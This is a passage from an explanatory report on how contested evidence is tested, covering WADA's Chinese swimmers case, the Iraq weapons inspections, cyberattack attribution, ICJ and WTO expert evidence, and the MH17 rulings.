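While that case was ending, WADA faced one in China in which it had no whistleblower and no second copy of any data. In March 2021 China's agency, CHINADA, reported that 23 of the 39 swimmers tested at a national competition in Shijiazhuang ten weeks earlier were positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug. The rules set no minimum level of the drug for a positive test.

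CHINADA blamed contaminated food at the hotel where most of the competitors had stayed. Chinese authorities took 910 samples there and found traces of the drug on seasoning carts, in a kitchen drain and in a ventilation hood. In June CHINADA decided that no swimmer had broken the rules. According to Swimming World's *WADA-Appointed Independent Prosecutor Exonerates WADA in Chinese Doping Case*, two of the 23, Zhang Yufei and Wang Shun, won gold medals in Tokyo that summer. The public did not learn of the tests until April 2024.

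WADA could have appealed to CAS but chose not to, for reasons that Cottier (2024) gives in *Investigation Report*. WADA still had doubts about the contamination story, but it thought that the evidence for it was solid and that no doping scenario was more likely. The swimmers came from seven clubs in different provinces, and 22 of the 28 positive samples contained less than a billionth of a gram of the drug per millilitre. WADA had also never appealed when groups of athletes tested positive because of contaminated food, the largest group being 109 young footballers in Mexico in 2011.

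Critics thought that WADA had accepted the account too readily. Earlier group contamination cases had involved drugs that farmers give to livestock, mostly clenbuterol, and none had involved trimetazidine, a heart drug. Nobody found out how it got into the kitchen. The hotel had closed after the competition and reopened before the test results came in, so the traces found there later don't establish when the drug arrived or who brought it. The evidence also came from the agency and government of the swimmers' own country.

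In April 2024, WADA itself chose Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor, to review its handling of the case. He found no favouritism towards China and judged the decision not to appeal reasonable. As precautions, he had forensic scientists check that WADA had given him its complete file, and he consulted his own expert on how the body processes drugs, who agreed with WADA's scientists.

But he did not formally interview WADA's staff, and he decided against retesting the samples, which the Beijing laboratory still had, because nobody had alleged falsification or error. After the Moscow case, that was not a strong reason. The argument for contamination depends partly on the very low concentrations, and only the Beijing laboratory had measured them. A second measurement elsewhere would have taken some weeks and removed the doubt about those concentrations, though it could not have shown how the drug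 reached the swimmers.

Cottier was more critical of procedure. WADA had not responded in substance to CHINADA's letters in March and April 2021, or to a draft decision in May. He called WADA's silence "curious", according to Firstpost's *Independent report clears WADA in Chinese swimmers case, adds rules need strengthening* (2024). He found no formal record of WADA's decision, only chains of emails. He also criticised WADA for not challenging CHINADA's departures from the rules, Sportstar reported. One departure was clearing the swimmers without provisionally suspending them, according to Swimming World's *Final Report on Chinese Doping Cases Casts Blame on CHINADA*.

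Cottier's task was to assess WADA's conduct, and he expressly declined to take on the role of CAS. CHINADA (2024) therefore overstated his report when it welcomed it as making clear that this was a case of group contamination. WADA's decision not to appeal was defensible on the science. But an appeal would have put CHINADA's evidence before arbitrators, and a published explanation in 2021 would have spared WADA much of the later suspicion.

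WADA's executive committee has since approved changes in five areas. WADA's *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation* (2024) drew these changes from Cottier's findings and a separate review for the international swimming federation. The United States, whose anti-doping agency was among the most vocal critics, withheld its 2024 contribution to WADA's budget.

In September 2026 the committee went further, despite American opposition. Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026) reports that from January 2027 the host country's agency will have no part in planning tests or choosing athletes to test at the Olympics and Paralympics. The American agency will be the first to lose that role, because the next Summer Games are in Los Angeles in 2028. The change would not have affected the Shijiazhuang tests, which took place at a national competition.

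## Intelligence and private forensics in Iraq and in cyberattacks

The arbitrators in the Moscow laboratory case could test a whistleblower's copy of a database against the original disks. Governments often make accusations without providing evidence that others can test in this way, because releasing it might expose an agent or an intercepted phone line. Security companies that investigate hacking also withhold data about their clients. Outsiders must then trust the accuser or check the claim some other way.

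### Claims and inspections in Iraq

In 2002 the United States and Britain accused Iraq of keeping chemical and biological weapons and reviving its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned on 27 November, after four years away, with wide rights of access under a new Security Council resolution. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, while UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

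Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the American case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, using intercepted conversations and satellite photographs. The record of the Council's *4714th meeting* (2003) contains the inspectors' reports of 7 March, twelve days before the war. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a largely American team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and published its main findings in 2004.

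| Accusation | What inspectors had reported by 7 March 2003 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq tried to buy uranium in Africa | Documents describing a deal with Niger were not authentic | No evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991 |
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges | The tubes were probably for rockets | Rockets were the best explanation |
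| Lorries carried laboratories for making biological weapons | Mobile food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment, but nothing banned | No mobile weapons laboratories |
| Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons | A few empty chemical warheads, and large gaps in Iraq's records | Iraq had destroyed its hidden stocks in the early 1990s, and only some old munitions remained |
| Iraq had missiles that broke the 150 km limit | True of the Al Samoud 2, of which Iraq had destroyed 34 under supervision | Iraq had also been designing missiles with a much longer range |

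The IAEA's inquiry into the tubes shows how much a good investigation could do in three months. Powell had argued that Iraq kept tightening the specifications, which seemed odd for a cheap rocket. The IAEA obtained design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and found that Iraqi engineers had copied the measurements of a few imported rockets, failed to make the copies work well, and changed the tolerances each time a new committee reviewed the project. Specialists in centrifuge manufacture also judged it highly unlikely that Iraq could have redesigned the tubes for enrichment.

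Powell told the Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, but secrecy kept the public from knowing that the doubters included the US Department of Energy's centrifuge specialists.

Inspectors compared the format, contents and signatures of the Niger documents with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. The CIA's secret paper *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted the IAEA's finding four days after the agency announced it. The United States had given the IAEA the documents only in February, with a warning that they might not be reliable.

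The accusation persisted after the forgery was exposed. Britain said its own claim about African uranium rested on other intelligence, which it did not publish, and inspectors can do little to discredit intelligence they have never seen. A British inquiry in 2004 called Britain's claim well founded, but the Iraq Survey Group found nothing to support it.

The mobile laboratories were a worse case. Powell relied mainly on an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who was living in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on reports, but the CIA did not interview him before the war. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. Inspectors acting on his account could stop lorries in Iraq, but they had no way to question him.

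### Why the inspections settled so little

Blix could not say that Iraq had no banned weapons. Iraq claimed to have destroyed large stocks in 1991 but had few records to prove it. UNMOVIC asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten accepted its terms. Inspectors found no underground factories with ground-penetrating radar, but they had used it only at certain sites.

Both sides could therefore quote him. In January he had told the Council that Iraq gave prompt access to all sites but one but needed to do more on substance, as UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) reported. Powell quoted his remark that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In a reply available on ReliefWeb, Iraq complained that Powell had left out the passages on its cooperation.

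The IAEA could be more definite about nuclear weapons than inspectors could be about anthrax. A nuclear weapons programme needs large, specialised plants, and the Agency had known about Iraq's plants since 1991. By March 2003 it had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no plausible sign that Iraq had revived its programme. Anthrax production needs much less space, so an inspection that finds nothing is weaker evidence that there is none.

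Blix told the Council that the remaining work would take months, not weeks or years. He also said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. Western intelligence agencies suggested sites, but Blix later said that inspectors had found something at only three of those they visited, and no weapons of mass destruction at any. This was a fair test of the intelligence, and the results should have worried the governments that supplied it.

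Nothing obliged Washington and London to wait for an answer, and they argued that existing resolutions already allowed them to use force. Blix (2003), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, recalled that his inspectors left Iraq on 18 March. He presented his work programme the next day, as the war began. The inspectors had been right on the main points, but this did not change the decision to go to war.

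### How investigators trace a cyberattack

Inspectors in Iraq knew which country to search. Investigators of a cyberattack may not, because a hacker can work from anywhere and route the attack through the computers of people who know nothing about it. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study funded by Microsoft, reviewed about twenty attacks. It explains that investigators may have to identify the machines used, then the people who carried out the attack, then whoever is ultimately responsible.

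Investigators combine several kinds of clue:

- **Shared code.** Hackers reuse their tools. In 2016 thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and a file-wiping function in their software matched one from the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures.
- **Servers.** Attackers control their software through other computers. Those who hit Sony carelessly used internet addresses linked to North Korean businesses.
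- **Working hours.** Timestamps show when programmers built the software. If they cluster between nine and six in one time zone, they suggest an office there, though a time zone usually covers many countries.
- **Language traces.** One of the thieves' fraudulent payment orders in the Bangladesh case had "fandation" for "foundation". The same misspelling in another attack would suggest the same author.
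- **Intelligence.** An intercepted conversation or an informant may reveal who gave the order, which code rarely does.

Some clues are ambiguous even when nobody has tampered with them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, contained the word "myrtus". Some experts took it for a biblical reference that pointed to Israel, while others read it as "my RTUs" (remote terminal units, a type of industrial equipment).

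Hackers can also plant clues. When attackers took the French channel TV5Monde off the air in 2015, they posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts, and most people blamed Islamic State. French investigators and the security firm FireEye later traced the attack to a Russian group.

A simple calculation shows how much damage forgery does. Suppose five groups are equally likely suspects. Group A leaves a certain piece of code in 80 per cent of its attacks, and the same code appears in 2 per cent of attacks by the others. If investigators find it, the probability that group A is responsible is

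(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 91 per cent

Now suppose the other groups have learned to copy the code and plant it in 20 per cent of their attacks. The same discovery gives

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 per cent

A second clue helps only if the same forger could not easily have planted it too. Investigators follow a group over years and many attacks because a false trail is harder to keep up for that long.

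### What "high confidence" means

American intelligence agencies state how likely a conclusion is separately from how much confidence they have in the evidence for it. Agencies can differ in their confidence. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had only moderate confidence. British analysts use fixed phrases for likelihood, such as "almost certain" for roughly 95 per cent or more.

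Private companies have no common scale for their confidence in attributing a cyberattack. They also use different names for the same attackers, so one Russian group is APT28 to FireEye, Sofacy to Kaspersky and Fancy Bear to CrowdStrike. Davis and colleagues point out that these companies have a commercial reason to publish early and boldly. Their claims call for caution, as does an AI company's accusation that another copied its model when the accuser holds the logs.

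A 95 per cent probability would easily meet the standard of proof in a civil court, but the court would want to see how the analysts reached that figure. A government that protects its sources asks everyone else to take the figure on trust.

### NotPetya and a coordinated accusation

On 27 June 2017 hackers distributed malware, later called NotPetya, through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files, which suggests the aim was destruction. It spread from Ukrainian offices to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

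Security researchers soon connected the code and methods to a group of hackers that had attacked Ukraine's power grid. Britain went further in February 2018, when its National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible and ministers then judged that the Russian government was. Countries including the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark also blamed Russia within a couple of days, but Russia denied responsibility.

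The governments that made the accusation may not have confirmed it independently. Five English-speaking countries, four of them among the accusers, share much of their intelligence, so several governments may have relied on the same intercept. The joint statements were better evidence of political will than of separate findings. They made it harder for Russia to treat the matter as a quarrel with one country, and they prepared the way for sanctions.

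The public got more detail only in October 2020, when American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. The indictment names the officers and describes what each is accused of doing. No court has tested these allegations, because the officers have not stood trial.

### The false trail in Olympic Destroyer

Another attack in that indictment disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. The software, Olympic Destroyer, knocked out the Games' website and wireless network. Researchers quickly found resemblances to North Korean, Chinese and Russian tools.

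The strongest clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden block of data, the "Rich header", in each program to record which tools built it. The header in one part of Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, the North Korean group suspected in the Sony and Bangladesh attacks. A matching header identifies a program's origin almost as reliably as a fingerprint, provided that nobody has tampered with it.

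Kaspersky's researchers compared the header with the rest of the program. According to the header, the programmers had used a Microsoft tool from 1998, but the code contained features that only a much later version could have produced. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus program.

This was excellent forensic work that anyone with a copy of the file could repeat. It removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the forger, since any skilled group could have copied the header. Other researchers found links between the attackers' servers and earlier Russian operations, and the American and British governments blamed the GRU.

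Kaspersky is a Russian company, and critics have accused it of going easy on Russian hackers. Here, if the indictment is right, it cleared one of the states that Russia's own military had tried to frame. The company's reputation mattered much less because others could check the result. Kaspersky has since argued on its research site, Securelist, for making technical attribution more transparent and accessible to outsiders.

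### Proposals for an attribution body

No international body attributes cyberattacks the way the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team attributes chemical attacks. In 2014 writers for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed a council of states that would attribute attacks and settle the resulting disputes. Microsoft later suggested an organisation modelled on the IAEA.

RAND's proposal leaves governments out. Davis and colleagues want a "Global Cyber Attribution Consortium" of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research institutes. A case would go as follows:

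1. The victim asks for an investigation and opens its computers to the Consortium.
2. The Consortium decides whether to take the case. RAND suggests that a minority of members should be able to accept one, as four of the nine judges can at the US Supreme Court.
3. Members analyse the evidence separately, then try to agree. If they can't, they record majority and minority opinions.
4. The people and organisations concerned see the main findings and may respond.
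5. The Consortium publishes its conclusion, its evidence and its level of confidence. It recommends no punishment.

RAND gives three reasons for excluding states: they won't share their evidence, they accuse others for political purposes, and they would steer the Consortium away from their own operations. The Internet Governance Project's *A global cyber attribution org* (2017) welcomed the exclusion, comparing it to the case for keeping governments out of running the internet. Excluding states also means that no treaty is needed and no state has a veto.

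The lack of intercepts would be a serious limitation, however. The Consortium could often identify only the hackers, not anyone who directed them, and RAND accepts that the Consortium would sometimes have to declare that only government intelligence could settle a case. In the case of Olympic Destroyer, it might have exposed the forged header but would have struggled to show who in Moscow, if anyone, had approved the attack.

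Publishing evidence can make it less useful. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant released more than 3,000 technical indicators when it accused a Chinese military unit of spying. Mandiant acknowledged that publication would shorten the indicators' useful life, since hackers change their tools once they know what defenders are looking for.

Staffing and funding would also be difficult. The best investigators work for competing firms, some with government ties. FireEye, for example, took early funding from the CIA's investment arm. RAND's examples of possible members include Kaspersky, Huawei and Microsoft. Such companies would find it even harder to work together now, because the United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024. RAND suggests start-up money from philanthropists or contributions from technology companies, but those companies' own products might be at fault in an attack.

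The most fundamental objection comes from governments that want to decide for themselves when to accuse. After hackers stole the records of 21.5 million people from the federal personnel office in 2015, American officials widely suspected China, but two years later the US government had made no formal accusation. A public accusation creates pressure to retaliate, and the United States also spies on other governments. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution.

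Governments' discretion over whether to publicize a violation has some value, since they may prefer a private warning to a public crisis. It also lets them expose their rivals and keep quiet about their friends. A body that took cases only at the victim's request would leave much of this discretion in place, because a ministry whose secrets had been stolen could choose not to request an investigation.

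### The UN process up to 2026

UN members have agreed on some rules but not on anyone to judge breaches. In 2015, a group of government experts adopted eleven norms, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding. Under norm B, states should consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to attribute. The experts' report adds that accusations against states should be substantiated, but it gives no standard of proof. UNIDIR's *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023) suggests that states build up their technical capacity to investigate.

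In July 2025, governments agreed by consensus to replace their temporary working groups with a permanent discussion forum, the Global Mechanism. It held its first full session on 20–24 July 2026. Its agenda covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for poorer countries. It has no investigators and no procedure for judging an accusation.

States still disagree about what should come next. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian information-security association. The EU and the Pacific island states want to apply the existing norms first. States also continue to attribute attacks outside the UN forum. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, Romania's delegate said the country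 had joined other EU states and allies a week earlier in condemning attacks by groups under Russian control.

The Mechanism works by consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto, as EU Cyber Direct observes in *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). States have already used a similar power to block 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. A single objection was enough, and states did not have to give reasons. Many of the excluded organisations run networks or investigate attacks. Two working groups, one on specific threats and one on building capacity, are due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026, and they may hear from a wider range of experts.

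Under these rules, the Mechanism could create an attribution body only if the states that other governments most often accuse agreed to it. The private consortium that RAND proposed would not need their consent, but nobody has set it up in the nine years since.

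## Expert evidence before judges and the MH17 rulings

RAND's consortium would let technical experts decide who carried out a cyberattack. International courts give such decisions to judges, who are nearly all lawyers. These judges have had to decide whether a mill polluted a river, whether a whale hunt was scientific and who was responsible for shooting down an airliner.

### Three ways to bring in an expert

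Each side usually hires its own experts. They have a reason to favour whoever pays them, but the other side's lawyers can question them in front of the judges. A court can also appoint its own experts, who are more likely to be neutral, but judges who can't follow the science may adopt the experts' conclusions without testing them.

Some courts put specialists on the bench. English admiralty judges have long sat with experienced mariners, called assessors, who advise on seamanship but do not vote. Europe's Unified Patent Court gives its technically qualified judges a vote. These specialists understand the evidence as it comes in and can ask better questions. But the parties can't cross-examine them or easily correct a mistake they make in the judges' private discussions.

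The ICJ may use all three methods. It has never appointed assessors and has appointed experts in only a few cases, so it relies mostly on the expert evidence the parties bring.

In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice that a mill in Uruguay was polluting the river between the two countries. Both governments brought scientists to the hearings, but the scientists spoke as members of the legal teams, so nobody could cross-examine them. In its 2010 judgment, the Court said it would have found them more useful as expert witnesses.

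The judges then worked through the conflicting data themselves. They decided, for example, that Argentina had not proved that the mill caused a bloom of algae in February 2009. They found by 11 votes to 3 that Uruguay had not broken its duties on pollution, but they also found that it had failed to inform and consult Argentina properly.

In their dissent, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued that the Court should have appointed its own experts. They also criticised its past habit of consulting specialists privately, because the parties never learned what advice the judges had received. They were right on both points. A private adviser has as much influence as a court-appointed expert, but the parties have no chance to point out the adviser's errors.

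### When one side holds the evidence

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and any witnesses or records on shore were under Albania's control.

In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the ICJ held that control of a territory does not prove that a government knows of everything that happens there, or require the government to prove its innocence. But the victim of a breach often can't get direct proof from a place that another state controls. The Court therefore let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

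The Court also appointed three naval officers, from the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, to find out whether anyone could have laid the mines unseen. They tested this on the Albanian coast with a blacked-out ship on a moonless night. Observers at a monastery above the channel heard the engine from 1,800 metres away and later saw the ship. Albania was also known to keep a close watch on the channel, so the Court concluded by 11 votes to 5 that Albania must have known of the mines and should have warned shipping. The Court never established who had laid them.

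The Court was cautious about adverse inference, which means concluding from a party's refusal to produce evidence that the evidence would have hurt it. Lawyers cite the case as authority for the practice, but the Court drew no such conclusion when Britain withheld some naval orders on grounds of secrecy. The Court also used what the minesweepers had found, even though it condemned Britain for sweeping the channel without Albania's consent.

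In the Bosnian genocide case, Bosnia wanted the full minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council as evidence of Belgrade's control over the Bosnian Serb forces. Serbia had supplied only a version with passages blacked out. In 2007 the ICJ declined to order Serbia to produce the full text, partly because Bosnia already had a mass of documents from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Court's vice-president, Al-Khasawneh, dissented, and he had the better argument. Those documents were a poor substitute for the pages most likely to show who gave the orders, especially when the standard of proof was as high as "fully conclusive".

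The Court used the tribunal's work sensibly. It gave great weight to facts that the tribunal's judges had found after a trial, because witnesses there had faced cross-examination. It generally gave no weight to a prosecutor's decision to include a charge in an indictment.

### Was the whale hunt reasonable?

Judges can also avoid some scientific disputes by asking an easier question. The whaling convention lets a state permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan cited this clause to justify an Antarctic programme called JARPA II, and Australia challenged the programme at the ICJ.

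The Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and did not try to decide whether the programme was good science. Both sides called scientists as witnesses this time, and the scientists faced cross-examination and questions from the judges. Lars Walløe, a Norwegian scientist called by Japan, conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose their sample sizes.

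The numbers did most of the damage:

| Species | Planned catch per year | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | About 850 | About 450 a year on average |
| Fin whale | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50 | None |

One of Japan's aims was to study how the three species competed, which is difficult with data on only one. Japan also planned its minke sample around a six-year period and the other two around twelve years. A shorter period requires a larger yearly catch, and the Court found no convincing reason for the difference. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales by the time of the judgment, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's aims.

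In March 2014 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that JARPA II was not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke its permits. Japan cancelled the next Antarctic catch, but in 2015 it started a smaller programme and excluded disputes over marine life from its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. It left the whaling convention in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters.

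The judges needed little biology for this because they mainly compared what Japan had planned with what it had done. The same test could be useful when an AI company says that an enormous training run was for medical research, but it would be less useful against a company that had prepared consistent documents in advance.

### Hormones in beef

Panels at the World Trade Organization (WTO) usually have three members, mostly trade lawyers and diplomats, and they consult outside scientists more readily than the ICJ does. The best-known case concerned Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. WTO rules allow a food ban stricter than international standards only if a risk assessment supports it. The United States and Canada said Europe had no such assessment.

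In the first case, the panel consulted six experts individually. They answered written questions and then met the panel and the parties. One of them, George Lucier, estimated that of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and perhaps one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated meat. The WTO's Appellate Body found this insufficient because it was one scientist's opinion, not the result of a study of the hormone residues in meat. Europe lost in 1998 and kept the ban. In 1999, arbitrators let the United States impose tariffs on $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada on a smaller amount.

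Europe then commissioned new studies and asked for the tariffs to end. A second panel consulted six experts, including two who had worked on the international committee's assessments of the same hormones. Europe objected because its new studies contradicted those assessments. In 2008 the Appellate Body agreed that choosing these two had denied Europe a fair hearing, since they were in effect reviewing criticism of their own work.

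It also found that the panel had gone too far by deciding which scientists it believed. A panel should instead:

1. Identify the scientific basis for the ban, which may be a minority view.
2. Check that it comes from a qualified and respected source.
3. Ask whether the reasoning from the evidence is objective and coherent.
4. Decide whether the results justify the ban.

This is a good division of labour between judges and scientists, and it protects a government that acts on a respectable warning before most scientists agree. It also makes experts harder to choose, because in a small field the people who know most about a question have often already published an answer to it. The same would be true of researchers who test frontier AI models.

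The Appellate Body reversed the panel's main findings but couldn't decide the scientific question. After twelve years of litigation, nobody had ruled on whether the new studies justified the ban. The two sides settled in 2009, with Europe importing more hormone-free beef and the United States reducing its tariffs.

### Proving a policy that nobody wrote down

Governments do not always publish the rules they follow. A WTO member can challenge an unwritten rule, but it has to prove exactly what the rule requires, that the rule is the accused government's own, and that officials apply it generally and will keep doing so.

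The Appellate Body set out this test in 2006, in a dispute over how the United States calculated whether foreign companies were selling goods too cheaply. American officials ignored any sales above the normal price, which made the companies look worse. No regulation required this. But the same lines of code appeared in the standard computer program they used for the calculation, and this, together with a long run of identical decisions, was enough to meet the test.

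The EU had less evidence against China. Chinese courts had begun to issue anti-suit injunctions, which barred owners of telecoms patents from suing in other countries, with fines of up to 1 million yuan (about €130,000) a day for violations. The EU asked China for information in 2021, and China replied that it had no duty to provide any.

Five such orders, all from 2020, formed the core of the EU's case. China said they were separate decisions that judges had made on the facts of each case. The objection is serious because five similar judgments may mean only that five patent owners behaved similarly. However, China's Supreme People's Court had made one of the orders and promoted the approach to lower courts as an example. The panel considered the orders and the official statements together and found that a policy existed.

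The panel still rejected most of the EU's claims. The EU appealed through the arbitration system that some members use now that the WTO's appeal court has no judges. In July 2025 the arbitrators reversed the panel on the main point and ruled that the policy undermined the rights of patent owners in other countries. They gave China 90 days to comply. The case had taken about three and a half years.

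The statements from the Supreme People's Court mattered most for attribution. Without an official endorsement, an accuser would need many more cases, or something like the American computer code.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Russian-backed separatists held much of the area and were fighting the Ukrainian army. In July 2015 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council proposal for an international criminal tribunal, so the case went to other forums.

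| Forum | What it had to decide | Who decided | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint investigation team | Whether there was enough evidence to charge anyone | Police and prosecutors from five countries | Almost five years from the crash to the charges | Four men charged |
| Dutch criminal court | Whether each man was guilty of murder | Three judges | Two years and eight months from the start of the trial | Three convicted, one acquitted |
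| Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Whether Russia broke a ban on using weapons against civil aircraft | Government representatives | Three years and two months from the complaint | Breach found; order to negotiate reparation |
| European Court of Human Rights | Whether Russia violated the right to life and other rights | 17 judges, unanimously | Five years from the Dutch application | Violations found; compensation left for later |

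#### From the wreckage to three convictions

The Dutch Safety Board, which looks for causes and does not assign blame, reported in 2015 that a Soviet-designed Buk anti-aircraft missile had exploded beside MH17's cockpit. Investigators had found bow-tie-shaped pieces of steel, typical of one type of Buk warhead, in the cockpit and in the body of a crew member. The Board could only narrow the launch site to an area of 320 square kilometres.

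The criminal investigation went further. The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a joint team, which used intercepted phone calls, phone-mast data, witnesses, satellite images, and photos and videos of a launcher on the road. In 2016 the team traced the launch to a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi. In 2018 it matched marks on the launcher to a vehicle of Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

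Only one of the four accused, Oleg Pulatov, sent lawyers to the trial, who could challenge the prosecution's evidence. The judges inspected the reconstructed wreck. The missile's Russian manufacturer, Almaz-Antey, had calculated a different launch site, and an examining magistrate asked Dutch and Belgian specialists to review its work. The judges preferred the specialists' conclusions, which fitted the photographs and calls.

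On 17 November 2022 the court convicted two Russians, Igor Girkin and Sergei Dubinsky, and a Ukrainian, Leonid Kharchenko, and sentenced them to life imprisonment. It acquitted Pulatov because it could not establish that he had contributed to the use of the missile. The court could not say who had fired it or why. None of the three has served any of the sentence.

The investigators stopped work in February 2023. They had strong indications, but not proof, that President Putin had approved the supply of the missile system. Putin is also immune from prosecution in Dutch courts until he leaves office, as Радіо Свобода's *Суд визнав відповідальність Росії* explained on the twelfth anniversary of the crash.

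#### A vote in Montreal

The 1944 Chicago Convention, which founded the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, lets the agency's Council settle disputes between members. The Netherlands and Australia filed a complaint with the Council against Russia over MH17 in March 2022. They relied on the convention's Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council upheld its jurisdiction in 2023. Russia stopped taking part in the summer of 2024, according to Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014*.

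On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the complaint was well founded in fact and in law. ICAO announced the result without reasons, which followed in a written decision on 30 June. The Council then had 36 members, and a decision needed 19 votes. Australia was a member but could not vote on its own case, and Russia had lost its seat in 2022. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) describes the vote only as a "large majority".

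The Council disclosed little about how it had decided. ICAO's *Summary of Decisions* (2025) for 30 June marks the closed part of that day's meeting "Not available". Pezzano (2026) pointed out in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* that ICAO still had not published the decision in March 2026, and that outsiders could read it only because Russia had attached it to its appeal. A body that blames a state for 298 deaths should publish its reasons.

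The ICAO Council told all three governments to immediately begin good-faith negotiations on full reparation, according to *1528th Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2025), by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the OSCE. The Council had never before decided the substance of a dispute between states.

#### Strasbourg did not need to know who fired

Two months after the vote, on 9 July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the crash as part of a much larger case over the conflict in Ukraine. It found that those who fired the missile had most likely mistaken MH17 for a military aircraft. It held Russia responsible because nobody had taken proper steps to check the target. The court also found that Russia had failed to investigate and that its denials had added to the relatives' suffering.

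The Court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it accepts strong and consistent inferences, and it can hold a state's refusal to cooperate against that state. Russia had taken no part in the later stages of the case. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, has since published a report on the judgment that covers this approach to evidence.

The Court did not have to decide whether Russian soldiers or separatists had fired the missile. It had already held that Russia controlled the separatist areas from May 2014, and it treated Russia as responsible for both groups. The Dutch court had also found Russian control from that month, but it did so to establish that the conflict was international.

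Russia left the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg court's parent organisation, in 2022, and a Russian law passed that year bars officials from carrying out the court's later judgments.

The agreement among these forums is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all relied largely on material from the joint investigation and an error there could have misled all of them. But the Dutch judges tested much of that material in a long public trial with a defence team present, which gives it more weight than the joint accusations over NotPetya.

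#### Russia's appeal

On 18 September 2025 Russia appealed to the ICJ against ICAO's decision. AP (2025) reported that Russia was contesting it "on all grounds". Russia's main argument is that the Chicago Convention does not apply to armed conflict. Under Article 89, in case of war the treaty does not affect the freedom of action of the states concerned, "whether as belligerents or as neutrals".

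Pezzano reports that the Council had read this more narrowly. In the Council's view, an attack that complies with the UN Charter or the laws of war does not breach Article 3 bis, but the article still covers unlawful attacks. Pezzano adds that a state that starts a war of aggression should not be able to use the war as an excuse, but concedes that this principle would be hard to apply here. The UN General Assembly condemned Russia's 2022 invasion as aggression, but no comparable ruling covers the fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

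The Council's reading seems more sensible, since a ban on shooting at airliners would otherwise stop applying where it is most needed. Russia's position is also awkward because Russia has always denied that its forces were fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014. It would presumably have to argue that a neutral state may also rely on Article 89.

Russia also challenges the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the attribution of the attack, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). It objects that the Council relied on the Dutch Safety Board and the joint investigation, both led by the Netherlands, which was a party to the case. This concern is fair and resembles Europe's objection to the hormone experts. But Russia weakened it by withdrawing before the final phase, when it could have challenged the reports directly.

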